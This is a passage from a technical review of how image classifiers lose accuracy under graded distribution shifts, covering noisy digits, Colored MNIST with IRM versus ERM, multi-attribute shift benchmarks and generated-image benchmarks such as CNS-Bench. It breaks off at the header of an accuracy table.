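Part of the ImageNet models' four-point lead on clean birds is probably an artefact of the scoring. Li and colleagues scored each level that the probe had trained on with held-out pictures from ImageNet's training set, and all other levels with pictures from its validation set. The ImageNet networks had been pre-trained on the training-set pictures, with labels, and their accuracy drops wherever the scoring switches to the validation set. In the resolution series, ImageNet's ViT-B/32 falls from 98.5%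 to 94.2% between levels 0 and 1. When the probe also trains on level 1, the drop moves to level 2, and when it trains on levels 0 to 4, the drop moves to level 5. CLIP shows no comparable drop. At level 1, where the pictures are new to both models, the two transformers are less than a point apart in both series, but the ImageNet ResNet-50 still leads CLIP's by three points on resolution and five on noise.

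The advantage of ImageNet pre-training under noise remains after this correction. From level 1 to level 5, the ViT-B/32 pre-trained on ImageNet loses 7 points, while CLIP's loses 29. When resolution is lowered, ImageNet's lead disappears by level 5 and returns only from level 7, so the gap does not widen steadily.

Linear probing may favour ImageNet as well. ImageNet pre-training arranged the features so that a linear classifier could separate these same species, whereas CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions. Full fine-tuning or CLIP's *zero-shot* mode, which needs no training images and picks the class name whose text best matches the picture, might rank the two differently. On the digits, which belong to none of ImageNet's categories, ImageNet features do better under rotation, but CLIP features do better under noise if the probe has trained only on clean digits.

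### Is noise too rare in the pre-training data?

Li and colleagues suspect that the pre-trained models are so sensitive to Gaussian noise because it is very rare in the images the models learned from. As support, they cite rotation, which is more common and does less harm. They did not count noisy images in either collection.

Li and colleagues' own results show that the rarity of noise in the pre-training data cannot be the whole explanation. Level 1 noise lowers the ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy by 59 points on digits but only 5 on birds, although the pre-training data is the same in both cases. Li and colleagues accept that the distance between the pre-training data and the new task matters too. Enlarging the digits for these networks may also have contributed to the drop on digits, if it turned the noise into blotches that look little like the grain in a photograph.

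Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that noise and blur no longer count as a distribution shift for models trained on web data. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, and easily found pictures resembling the noisy, blurred and compressed ones in ImageNet-C. Such pictures could still be rare in LAION-400M, however, and OpenAI trained CLIP on a different collection.

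Li, Klein and colleagues provide good evidence that exposure matters. They designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. Modern models lose little accuracy across the severity levels of ImageNet-C, but their accuracy falls sharply on the new distortions. When the researchers fine-tuned a large CLIP-type transformer on distorted images, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics.

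Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, tried instead to remove a model's earlier exposure to the test domains. They trained CLIP's ViT-B/32 not to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on other data. Zero-shot accuracy on DomainNet's clip art fell to 53.0%, against 67.0% for a control model given only the ordinary training. On ImageNet the difference was about three points. The procedure damages features the model already has, so the result only approximates a model that never saw clip art.

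Other studies describe how the features change. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), earlier work by Bao and colleagues found that CLIP's features bunch together as corruption gets worse, both within and between classes. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examined linear probes on 15 frozen encoders for images of blood cells. When the dataset changed, the main measurable effect was a shift in each feature's average value. Such a shift would fit the digit results well, because it can push images across a classifier's boundary while leaving the classes separable, so a new probe can correct for it.

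### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

None of the more recent studies described here repeats the digit experiment with newer networks, so the evidence for the collapse at level 1 still comes from four older ones. Noise is still a particular weakness of pre-trained models, but how much accuracy they lose varies widely. In *SwordBench*, Gaussian and shot noise were the only two of 19 corruptions that consistently lowered accuracy across several CLIP-type networks. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), noise was also among the corruptions that affected vision-language models most, though the models were fairly robust to many others.

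The closest recent counterpart to the 2023 method is an evaluation in *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a family of networks that learn from images without labels or captions. Linear classifiers trained on the largest model's frozen features were the most robust on ImageNet-C of the models compared. These good results evidently do not carry over to the smallest model, which did badly on noisy versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 in *Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026). Between severity levels 2 and 3 of Gaussian noise, the accuracy of the unadapted DINOv3 ViT-S/16 fell from 41.3% to 26.0%, and that of CLIP's ViT-B/32 from 59.5% to 45.8%. Measured above the 10% expected from guessing, DINOv3 lost about half of its accuracy and CLIP lost 28%.

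Newer CLIP-type models are not always more robust. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) had models return a list of possible classes, intended to include the right one 90% of the time. Averaged over noise, compression and motion blur, the share of lists containing the right class fell from 90.5% at severity 1 to 86.6% at severity 5 for OpenAI's CLIP, and from 88.5% to 70.0% for the newer SigLIP. Under the strongest noise, SigLIP's share was 53%. These figures are not accuracies, because a model can keep its share high by returning longer lists. Under the strongest noise, the average list grew to between 146 and 271 classes, depending on the model.

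*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closest to reproducing the sudden collapse. In a task that involved recognising people, ALIGN was the most accurate model on clean images, but its accuracy fell almost to chance under slight noise, while CLIP and SigLIP remained fairly stable.

The 2023 curves for resolution still look typical. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 CLIP-type networks zero-shot on 15 datasets. The average accuracy of one network, EVA-B/16, is 69.6% at 224 pixels, 68.8% at 128 and 65.2% at 64, then drops to 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16. CLIP's ViT-B/32 on the birds also holds up well down to about 67 pixels, then falls steeply. Larger networks were generally more robust, and CLIP's ResNets were the least robust. Pathak and colleagues also trained a small set of added inputs on low-resolution pictures while keeping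 the network frozen. For MetaCLIP, this raised accuracy at 16 pixels from 23.4% to 30.2% but lowered it by 1.5 points at full resolution.

Probing only a network's final features may also understate what it can do. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that linear probes on a transformer's middle layers outperform those on the last layer when the new images differ strongly from the pre-training data. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports the same pattern for a ViT-B pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. The final layer did well on flowers and ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, while the middle layers were more useful on images with altered contrast or speckle noise. Both studies examine the gap between pre-training and the new task. Whether a middle-layer probe trained on clean digits would stay accurate on noisy ones is a separate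 question, and networks from 2023 would be enough to test it.

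## Coloured digits and controlled scenes: when a misleading cue weakens and reverses

Noise, rotation and lower resolution change how an image looks, but the same features still identify the object. Under correlation shift, a cue that used to predict the label becomes less reliable or begins to predict the wrong label. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for this kind of shift and built Colored MNIST to demonstrate it. The dataset is simple enough that one can calculate the possible accuracy curves without training a network.

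### Straight lines through one point

The task is to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels wrong. The severity level is *e*, the probability that a digit's colour disagrees with its assigned label, even if that label is wrong. It is 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training domains and usually 0.9 in the test domain. As *e* rises to 0.5, colour becomes a weaker cue until it carries no information. Above 0.5, colour indicates the opposite label more often than not.

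A classifier that looks only at colour has an accuracy of 1 − *e*. One that looks only at shape, and recognises every digit, is right 75% of the time whatever *e* is, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. The two curves cross at *e* = 0.25:

| *e* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90 | 80 | 75 | 50 | 10 |
| Shape only | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Most classifiers use both cues, so what matters is which one they follow when the two conflict. With probability 0.25(1 − *e*), colour matches the label and shape does not. With probability 0.75*e*, it is the other way round. Following colour instead of shape in every conflict therefore changes accuracy by 0.25(1 − *e*) − 0.75*e*, which simplifies to 0.25 − *e*. If a classifier follows colour in a share *w* of the conflicts, its accuracy is

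$$a(e) = 0.75 + w\,(0.25 - e)$$

Every such curve is a straight line through 75% accuracy at *e* = 0.25, and its downward slope equals the classifier's reliance on colour.

Real networks misread some digits, but their accuracy still changes linearly with *e*. In each domain, the colour agrees with the label in a share 1 − *e* of the images and disagrees in the rest. A trained network has a fixed expected accuracy on each of these two groups, and changing *e* only changes their weights in the average. Accuracy therefore cannot collapse suddenly, as ERM's does on noisy digits. Two test domains are enough to determine the whole line, so the informative experiments on Colored MNIST are those that change the training data and measure how the slope changes.

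### Why ERM relies on colour

In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. The best possible classifier for this data adds the two cues' log-odds, which are 1.73 for colour and 1.10 for shape. Because colour's are larger, the classifier always gives the same answer as colour alone. Shape affects only its confidence, which is 94% when the cues agree and 65% when they conflict. Using shape as well lowers the expected loss from 0.42 for colour alone to 0.35. At *e* = 0.9, the classifier's accuracy is 10%.

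ERM is thus minimising its objective, and more data of the same kind would only bring its accuracy closer to 10%. In practice, networks' accuracy doesn't fall that far. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, measured 83.6% for ERM at *e* = 0.1, 79.2% at 0.2 and 28.3% at 0.9. Accuracy fell by 55 points from the first level to the last, whereas a pure colour classifier's would fall by 80.

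Zheng and Teng also swapped the two colours in the test images to see how much the networks depended on them. A swap turns a domain with setting *e* into one with setting 1 − *e*, so it gives another point on the curve. ERM scored 36.7% on the *e* = 0.2 images with swapped colours, equivalent to *e* = 0.8. A straight line between the measurements at 0.1 and 0.9 predicts 76.7% at 0.2 and 35.2% at 0.8, both within three points of the measured values.

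The same reasoning explains the Colored MNIST scores in DomainBed, which average over three choices of test domain. When the test domain is one of the two with reliable colours, the training data include the reversed domain, so colour is almost useless on average. The classifier that does best on the training data uses shape and scores 75% on the test domain. When the reversed domain is the test domain, the classifier that does best on the training data uses colour and scores 10%. The average over the three test domains is 53.3%, close to the 52.0% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ERM with training-domain validation.

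IRM does no better under this rule, which can discard the runs in which IRM succeeds. When the test domain is the reversed one, a network that uses only shape scores ten points less on the validation images than one that uses colour. With test-domain validation, IRM reaches 70.2%, close to the 75% of a perfect shape classifier. Leave-one-domain-out selection was the worst of the three rules, giving ERM 34.2% and IRM 36.3%, both below the 50% expected from chance.

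### How much the training domains differ

IRM needs the cue's reliability to differ between training domains, and Zheng and Teng tested how much the size of this difference matters. They trained some networks on domains with *e* = 0.1 and 0.2 and others on domains with *e* = 0.1 and 0.5, then measured accuracy in per cent at *e* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9. RDM matches the distributions of losses across domains. The last row shows results for ERM networks given only grey digits.

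| Method | Trained on 0.1 and 0.2: tested at 0.1 | Tested at 0.9 | Trained on 0.1 and 0.5: tested at 0.1 | Tested at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.6 | 28.3 | 76.3 | 49.5 |
| VREx | 83.1 | 28.0 | 74.7 | 49.4 |
| RDM | 81.5 | 33.1 | 70.6 | 54.6 |
| IRM | 85.2 | 15.2 | 63.8 | 57.4 |
| ERM on grey digits | 64.6 | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.5 |

With the first pair, IRM did worse than ERM on the reversed domain and lost 70 points between the two levels, compared with only 6 for the second pair. The grey networks, which cannot use colour, reach about 65% instead of 75%, probably because they memorise some of the wrong labels. IRM's 57.4% is therefore within about seven points of what this training set-up achieves without the misleading cue. These figures are approximate, since IRM with the first pair scored 82.1% at *e* = 0.2, where no classifier's expected accuracy on new images can exceed 80%.

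The larger difference increases IRM's penalty on using colour. For a classifier that uses only colour and fits the pooled data as well as possible, the penalty before weighting rises from 0.0075 with the first pair to 0.029 with the second. The variance that VREx penalises has the same two values for this classifier, yet VREx did no better than ERM with either pair. A larger penalty on colour is evidently not enough if the weight λ or the selection rule doesn't suit the method.

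Zheng and Teng conclude that a large shift between training domains helps a network learn stable predictions, even with ERM. This explanation cannot be right as it stands for ERM, which ignores the boundaries between domains. ERM treats equal amounts of data with *e* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.5 as a single domain with *e* = 0.3. For ERM, the change was in the average *e*, which rose from 0.15 to 0.30, passing the crossing point at 0.25. In the second pair, colour is right only 70% of the time and shape 75%, so the best classifier for the pooled data follows shape.

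Their most detailed experiment makes this visible. They kept the first training domain at *e* = 0.1, moved the second one in small steps and trained ERM each time. These are some of the results:

| *e* in the second training domain | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average *e* in training | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ERM accuracy at *e* = 0.1 | 84 | 81 | 81 | 76 | 75 | 73 |
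| ERM accuracy at *e* = 0.9 | 28 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 54 | 56 |

An ideal learner's accuracy at *e* = 0.9 would jump from 10% to 75% as soon as the average passed 0.25. The real networks shift gradually from colour to shape, and still rely partly on colour after it has clearly become the weaker cue.

IRM does use the domain boundaries, so its improvement could come from the average, the difference or both, since the experiment changed them together. Training on *e* = 0 and *e* = 0.3 would separate the two effects, because the average would stay at 0.15 while the difference would be three times as large as in the first pair. ERM should then do no better than on the first pair, and any gain for IRM would come from the difference.

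Zheng and Teng also offer mathematical bounds in support of their conclusion. As stated, the bounds hold for any learning method, even one that ignores its data, so a condition must be missing. The bounds also require more than three training domains, but the experiment has two.

### Wrong labels in the training data

The wrong labels in Colored MNIST are essential to the problem. If fewer than 15% of the labels were wrong, shape would predict them better than colour in the pooled data, and ERM would tend to rely on shape. Qiao and Low varied the share of wrong labels and measured accuracy at *e* = 0.9 after training at *e* = 0.1 and 0.2. They used labelled data from the test domain to choose among networks, so the figures show what the methods can do under favourable selection.

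| Wrong labels | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 96.8 | 89.5 | 86.5 | 76.6 | 73.2 |
| VREx | 96.7 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 57.8 |
| GroupDRO | 97.3 | 91.1 | 84.5 | 74.9 | 48.3 |
| ERM | 97.1 | 89.2 | 77.8 | 63.1 | 39.5 |
| Mixup | 97.3 | 90.8 | 82.3 | 66.4 | 24.7 |

Without wrong labels, the misleading colours barely affect any of the five methods. With 25% of labels wrong, IRM leads ERM by 34 points, although IRM's result is uncertain, with a standard error of 9 points. If Qiao and Low flipped test labels at the same rate, as the standard dataset does, even a perfect shape classifier would lose 25 points. The flipped labels could then account for all of IRM's 24-point loss, while most of ERM's 58-point loss would be due to colour.

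The methods rank very differently on coloured digits than on noisy digits. Mixup, which was the best method on noisy digits with the small network, is last on coloured digits. IRM, which hardly differed from ERM on noisy digits, is the best. CORAL tolerated more noise than ERM, but on coloured digits with 25% wrong labels it scores 37.2%, slightly below ERM. CORAL matches features across domains, which does not remove colour because both colours are about equally common in both training domains and only their relation to the label differs.

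In the standard dataset, colours are assigned after some labels have been flipped, and they follow the flipped labels, so colour is the better predictor in training. Qiao and Low also analyse the case where labels are flipped after the colours are assigned. Shape is then at least as good a predictor as colour, and with unlimited data ERM would learn to use it. With limited data and a large network, ERM may not, because the network can reach zero training loss with either rule by memorising the exceptions.

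In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, colour agrees with the correct label 85% of the time. If all the labels are correct, a network that classifies by colour has to memorise 150 exceptions, and one that classifies by shape has none. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the colour network has to memorise 325 exceptions and the shape network 250. Shape's advantage therefore falls from 150 images to 75, and it would disappear if half the labels were wrong.

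Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising an image takes additional weight. For linear classifiers with many more inputs than training images, Qiao and Low prove that the colour solution has the smaller weights, with high probability, if

$$\|w_{\text{shape}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{colour}}\|^2 \;\geq\; n\,(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left side is the additional weight needed to represent shape, which is usually the more complicated feature. On the right, *n* is the number of images, γ the share in which colour agrees with the correct label, η the share of wrong labels, and *C* the average weight needed to memorise one image. More wrong labels or a more reliable colour make the right side smaller, so the network is more likely to rely on colour. More data makes it larger and favours shape. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and a misleading feature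 that was right 99% of the time, ERM classified the exceptions almost perfectly until the researchers added wrong labels, and more training data reduced the resulting errors.

The theorem does not cover the convolutional networks used on Colored MNIST, but their behaviour fits it. With 25% of labels wrong, Mixup networks reproduced 77.7% of the wrong labels in their training data, ERM networks 74.5%, GroupDRO 54.5%, VREx 41.2% and IRM 26.8%. Methods that reproduced more of the wrong labels were less accurate at *e* = 0.9, without exception.

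The advantage mostly disappears on photographs. Qiao and Low rearranged Waterbirds and CelebA into two training domains each, one with twice as many counterexamples to the misleading cue as the other. On Waterbirds, IRM's accuracy on the worst group was 78.5% and ERM's was 81.5%. On CelebA, IRM reached 75.4% and ERM 71.7%, a difference smaller than IRM's standard error. With 10% of labels wrong, IRM was less accurate than ERM on both datasets, while VREx beat ERM by 2.0 points on Waterbirds and 4.5 on CelebA. With 25% wrong, VREx was 1.5 points ahead of ERM on Waterbirds and 5 points behind on CelebA.

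One explanation Qiao and Low suggest is that the cue's reliability differed by less than two percentage points between the training domains, compared with ten in Colored MNIST. Zheng and Teng's results for IRM make this plausible. Pre-training and early stopping also left the networks less time to memorise wrong labels. Gender, the misleading cue in CelebA, may be harder to learn than hair colour, whereas a digit's colour is much easier to learn than its shape.

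### Scenes with known shapes and colours

Colored MNIST has two labels, two colours and very small images. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) compared 19 methods on a broader range of scenes and trained more than 85,000 models. Their six datasets record several attributes of each image. Four show simple objects: dSprites has flat shapes, Shapes3D has solids in a computer-generated room, MPI3D has objects on a robot arm, and SmallNORB has toys under changing light. The other two are Camelyon17, which has tissue slides, and iWildCam, which has wildlife photographs from fixed cameras.

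They varied the strength of the misleading cue by changing the number of counterexamples in training. In dSprites, the label is the shape, and in most of the training data each shape has its own colour. They then added *N* images in which shape and colour were independent. *N* has to be at least 1, since otherwise a classifier could not learn from the data whether the label refers to shape or colour. In the test data all combinations are equally common, so a classifier that uses only colour gets a third of the images right. As at *e* = 0.5 in Colored MNIST, the cue is therefore useless at test time but not reversed. On Camelyon17, they used the hospital as the cue, so each hospital's slides in the main training data either all showed tumours or all showed none.

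Learned data augmentation with CycleGAN, an image-translation network, was the most consistently successful method against such cues when results were averaged over the datasets. The network first learns to change one attribute of an image, such as an object's colour, while leaving the rest alone. The classifier then trains on altered images whose colours are random, so colour no longer predicts the label. To use this method, someone must know which attribute is misleading and record it for every training image. The method also fails if the alterations damage the object's shape.

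Pre-training on ImageNet and simple augmentation with random crops and colour changes also helped on average. The domain-generalisation methods, including IRM, CORAL, Mixup and DANN, brought limited gains and were rarely much better than simple augmentation. The baseline was somewhat stronger than plain ERM because Wiles and colleagues trained it more often on rare combinations of attributes. They selected models using data that resembled the training set. Unlike in Colored MNIST, this did not penalise networks that ignored the cue, because the labels were correct and a network that uses only shape can also score close to 100% on such data.

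No method was best in every test. Wiles and colleagues also tested *low-data drift*, where some values of an attribute are rare in training, and *unseen data shift*, where they are absent. When a colour was rare, pre-training was the most consistent method. When values were absent, pre-training was best on the four datasets of simple objects, but augmentation or DANN was best on Camelyon17. On iWildCam, a vision transformer and a simple fully connected network did best, though the transformer was often among the worst models elsewhere.

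The effect of an individual augmentation also depended on the dataset. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but harmful on Camelyon17. Inverting image brightness helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam. Wiles and colleagues attribute this to whether an augmentation imitates a real source of variation in the data. If it does not, the network uses capacity learning to ignore changes that never occur.

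The difficulty of the task also depended on which attribute was the label. When the researchers made colour the label in dSprites and withheld some shapes from training, every method classified the new shapes almost perfectly. The task was much harder when shape was the label and a colour was withheld. As with the digits, a network learns colour so easily that it is unlikely to rely on shape instead.

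Wiles and colleagues also varied the share of wrong labels in the low-data setting, and found that the relative performance of the methods stayed reasonably consistent. This does not contradict Qiao and Low, because no cue was tied to the label in that setting. Shrinking the training set made more difference. With less data, simple augmentation did poorly, while pre-training and learned augmentation remained useful.

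### Several shifts at once

Outside the laboratory, a misleading cue may occur alongside other changes. For example, one hospital might have supplied most of the tumour slides in a training set, while the test slides come from a new scanner. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) examined such combinations in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets from eight datasets, with more than 100,000 models in total.

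They created the shifts themselves for five of the datasets, combining the three types that Wiles and colleagues had defined by assigning each to a different attribute. For example, the background colour might predict the shape in training while some object colours are missing. With three attributes, each dataset has 9 single shifts and 24 combinations. The remaining pairs came from three real-world collections: iWildCam, Camelyon17 and the satellite images of fMoW. Misleading cues always came with 1% counterexamples, so the study compares types of shift but does not measure how accuracy changes as a cue weakens.

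On average, combined shifts were harder than single ones, and three were harder than two. The misleading cue was the exception. It was the hardest single shift, harder even than the other two combined, and adding a second shift to it lowered accuracy very little. For this comparison, Jeon and colleagues made the training sets the same size, which they could do only for dSprites and CelebA.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent for some of the methods, with networks trained from scratch or pre-trained on ImageNet. RandAugment and AutoAugment apply varied transformations to the training images. L2D learns to change the images' style, and PnD is designed to detect misleading cues and remove their influence.

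| Method | Created shifts, from scratch | Created shifts, pre-trained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 baseline | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| L2D | 66.4 | 82.6 | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| PnD | 68.2 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| GroupDRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |

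Pre-training raises the baseline by 19 points on the created shifts, twice as much as the best augmentation does. IRM is below the baseline in all four columns. Jeon and colleagues conclude that augmentation works best overall on both kinds of data, but for the real-world collections this is true only of pre-trained networks. With networks trained from scratch, every augmentation method did worse than the baseline on those collections.

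The researchers also tested seven vision-language models from 2024 or earlier, including CLIP and GPT-4o, without further training. The models averaged 82.3% on the created shifts but only 32.2% on the real-world collections, which include specialised tasks such as recognising tumour tissue. The created shifts test these models less because the models never train on the data that contain the misleading cue.

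Jeon and colleagues report that a method that helps against one type of shift tends to help against the others as well. Ye and colleagues had earlier found that, on ordinary benchmarks, most methods beat ERM on at most one of the two main types of shift. The choice of methods probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Augmentation produced the largest gains in the newer study, and it also raised accuracy when there was no shift. Much of the gain across shifts may therefore come from a generally better classifier, not a specific ability to ignore misleading cues. The results on coloured and noisy digits give little reason to expect similarly broad gains from methods that target one kind of shift, such as IRM.

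## Generated photographs with continuously adjustable shift

Collections of real photographs rarely form a graded series, and the shifts that are easy to grade, such as added noise or coloured digits, look artificial. Two benchmarks use image generators to produce realistic pictures with adjustable shift. Friedman and Chowers take test pictures from parts of a generator's range increasingly far from the part used for training. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) adds weather or an artistic style to generated pictures in adjustable amounts. Both studies show how accuracy changes as shift grows in pictures that resemble ordinary photographs, but they mainly compare architectures and training data, and neither tests domain-generalisation methods such as IRM or CORAL.

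### Drawing training and test sets from a latent space

An image generator turns a list of random numbers, the *latent code*, into a picture. Friedman and Chowers use EDM, a diffusion model that starts from noise and removes it step by step. They add no further randomness, so the same code and class label always give the same picture. They also assume that different codes give different pictures and that a small change in the code changes the picture only slightly.

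To create a shift, they take the training codes from one region of the latent space and the test codes from another. Their measure of intensity, the share of the test region outside the training region, is then

$$\mathcal{I} = 1 - \frac{|\mathrm{supp}(p_{\text{train}}) \cap \mathrm{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|}{|\mathrm{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|}$$

Here supp(*p*) is the support of the distribution *p*, and the bars stand for its size. If three quarters of the test region lies inside the training region, the intensity is 0.25.

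Friedman and Chowers built three types of shift, each for pictures like those in CIFAR-10 and for ten ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels:

- In the *extend shift*, the training codes cover half of a sphere, and the test codes cover a larger part of it. The angle by which the test region reaches past the edge sets the severity.
- In the *overlap shift*, the test codes cover a half-sphere of the same size, turned away from the training one by an adjustable angle.
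- In the *truncation shift*, the training codes vary less than the generator's usual codes do, and the test codes spread out further from the centre.

The nearest-neighbour distance, their stand-in for finite sets of images, is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_M}{M}$$

where *M* is the number of test images and $d_i$ the distance from the *i*-th test image to the training image closest to it. This average is above zero even without a shift, because new images are never identical to the training images. What matters is how much it rises.

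The regions overlap less than the description suggests. The code for a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. Under the published recipe for the extend shift, the training codes therefore lie in a ring about 45° from a fixed direction, with a standard deviation of only half a degree. Extending the region by 10° moves the ring by 5°, so hardly any test codes fall where the training codes are. If support means the region that holds 99% of the codes, the intensity is already close to 1. Friedman and Chowers acknowledge that their definition ignores how densely a distribution fills its support. The nearest-neighbour distance is therefore the better measure of severity in these experiments.

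### A nearly straight decline

Friedman and Chowers trained various common classifiers on the unshifted pictures and tested them on increasingly severe shifts. Every classifier lost accuracy under all three shifts, although the pictures seem to people to change very little. Accuracy fell most under the truncation shift.

They then plotted the loss of accuracy against the nearest-neighbour distance for the CIFAR-10 versions of the shifts. The points lie roughly along a straight line, whose slope they call the *robustness slope*. A slope of zero means that a model loses no accuracy as the test images move away from the training data, and a strongly negative slope means that it loses accuracy quickly. The loss may not be linear in the angle or spread that the experimenter sets, because equal changes in the code can move the images by different distances.

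Augmenting the training images with RandAugment raised every model's accuracy on unshifted pictures and made accuracy fall more slowly as the shift grew. The models still lost about 10% between the training distribution and the shifted ones. Friedman and Chowers suggest that augmentation widens the support of the training data, which would reduce the shift the models face.

To separate the amount of data from its variety, they trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on twice as many pictures from the same half-sphere. Its robustness to the overlap shift barely changed. When they drew the training pictures from the whole latent space instead, the accuracy curve was flat. They conclude that the range of the training data matters, not just the number of pictures. The flat curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because all directions are equally likely in the whole latent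 space, so no overlap angle is further from this training set than any other. Even a network that performs badly on unfamiliar pictures should therefore produce a flat curve.

Models with stronger *inductive bias*, meaning more built-in assumptions about images, were also more robust to the overlap shift. Friedman and Chowers compared four models, which they list from weak to strong bias: a support vector machine (an older type of classifier with no built-in knowledge of images), MLP-Mixer, a vision transformer and ResNet-20. A convolutional network such as ResNet-20, for example, looks for the same local patterns everywhere in a picture. This ranking applies to models trained only on a small generated dataset, where built-in assumptions have to make up for limited data.

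A straight decline is easier to extrapolate than the sudden collapse on noisy digits, but generator errors may contribute to the decline. The generator can produce faulty pictures from codes far from the centre. At the largest spread in the truncation shift, the ImageNet pictures had such strong artefacts that Friedman and Chowers usually left them out. They assume that the class stays the same at every severity and report no human labelling to confirm this.

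### Adding snow with a scaled adapter

Dünkel and colleagues test how well classifiers already trained on real images recognise generated ones. The shifts are also recognisable changes, such as snow or cartoon style, whereas a rotation of latent codes has no obvious real-world meaning.

Asking a generator for "a hen" and then for "a hen in heavy snow" gives two pictures that may differ in pose and composition as well as snow, with nothing in between. Dünkel and colleagues instead adapt a technique from *Concept Sliders* (2023). They leave the weights θ of the generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 unchanged and add a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a correction to the weight matrices that needs few parameters because it is a product of much thinner matrices. The weights in use are then

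$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

where the scale *s* sets the amount of shift. Training pushes the adapted generator towards pictures that are probable under both descriptions, "hen" and "hen in heavy snow". After training, *s* = 0 gives the original picture, and larger values add more snow.

A diffusion model sets the layout of a picture early in denoising and the details later. Dünkel and colleagues therefore apply the adapter that produces the shift only during the last 75% of the denoising steps, so the subject mostly stays in place. They trained a separate adapter for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, 1,400 in all, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. Eight shifts are styles, such as painting, tattoo and plush toy, and six are weather or air conditions: snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. Each shift has five levels, with adapter scales from 0.5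 to 2.5, in addition to the unshifted pictures.

Pictures from the plain generator also differ from ImageNet's photographs before any shift is applied. To narrow this gap, Dünkel and colleagues learned a new text code for each class from the ImageNet images. With these codes, ResNet-50's accuracy on unshifted, unfiltered pictures rose from 68% to 74%.

### Removing pictures that no longer show their class

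A strong adapter can make a saxophone unrecognisable, and a classifier should not be penalised for failing to identify it. Dünkel and colleagues measured how often this happens in a set of pictures with snow or a cartoon style. They accepted the easy cases automatically, and people judged about 2,700 difficult ones. Of 2,966 pictures that showed their class without a shift, 98% still clearly did at scale 1, 84% at scale 2 and 71% at scale 2.5. Unless such unrecognisable pictures are filtered out, much of the accuracy loss at the strongest level could come from the generator.

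Their filter runs four tests on each picture and removes it if at least two flag it. Two tests use CLIP to compare the picture with the text "a picture of a hen" and with the same text plus a description of the shift. The other two compare the picture's features with those of its unshifted version, one using CLIP and the other using DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images.

| Filter | Unrecognisable pictures removed | Good pictures removed by mistake | Correct decisions |
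|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text comparison | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| Four combined tests | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The choice of filter changes the accuracy curve. Without one, ResNet-50's accuracy falls much too steeply, because the test includes pictures that show no recognisable object. With the CLIP filter it falls too little, because many of the good pictures the filter removes by mistake are hard to classify. The combined filter gives a curve close to the one for human-labelled pictures, at least for the two shifts where Dünkel and colleagues could compare them.

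The benchmark contains 192,168 of the 420,000 generated pictures, or 46%. A series is kept only if its pictures at all scales pass the filter, so every level shows the same scenes, as in NoisyMNIST. But a scene that becomes unrecognisable at scale 2.5 is also removed from the milder levels, so the remaining scenes withstand the adapter unusually well. ResNet-50 correctly classifies 91% of the remaining pictures when they are unshifted, compared with 80% of real ImageNet validation photographs. Part of this difference comes from the choice of 100 classes.

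In a final check of 300 random pictures, people found three (1%) that did not show their class. This rate is an average over all shift levels and may be higher at the strongest one.

### Accuracy of more than 40 classifiers

The next table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over the 14 shifts, of some of the networks in *CNS-Bench*. All of them classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so random guessing would give 0.1%. The last column is the relative corruption error (lower is better), the ImageNet-C score that compares a network's loss of accuracy with AlexNet's.

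| Network | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
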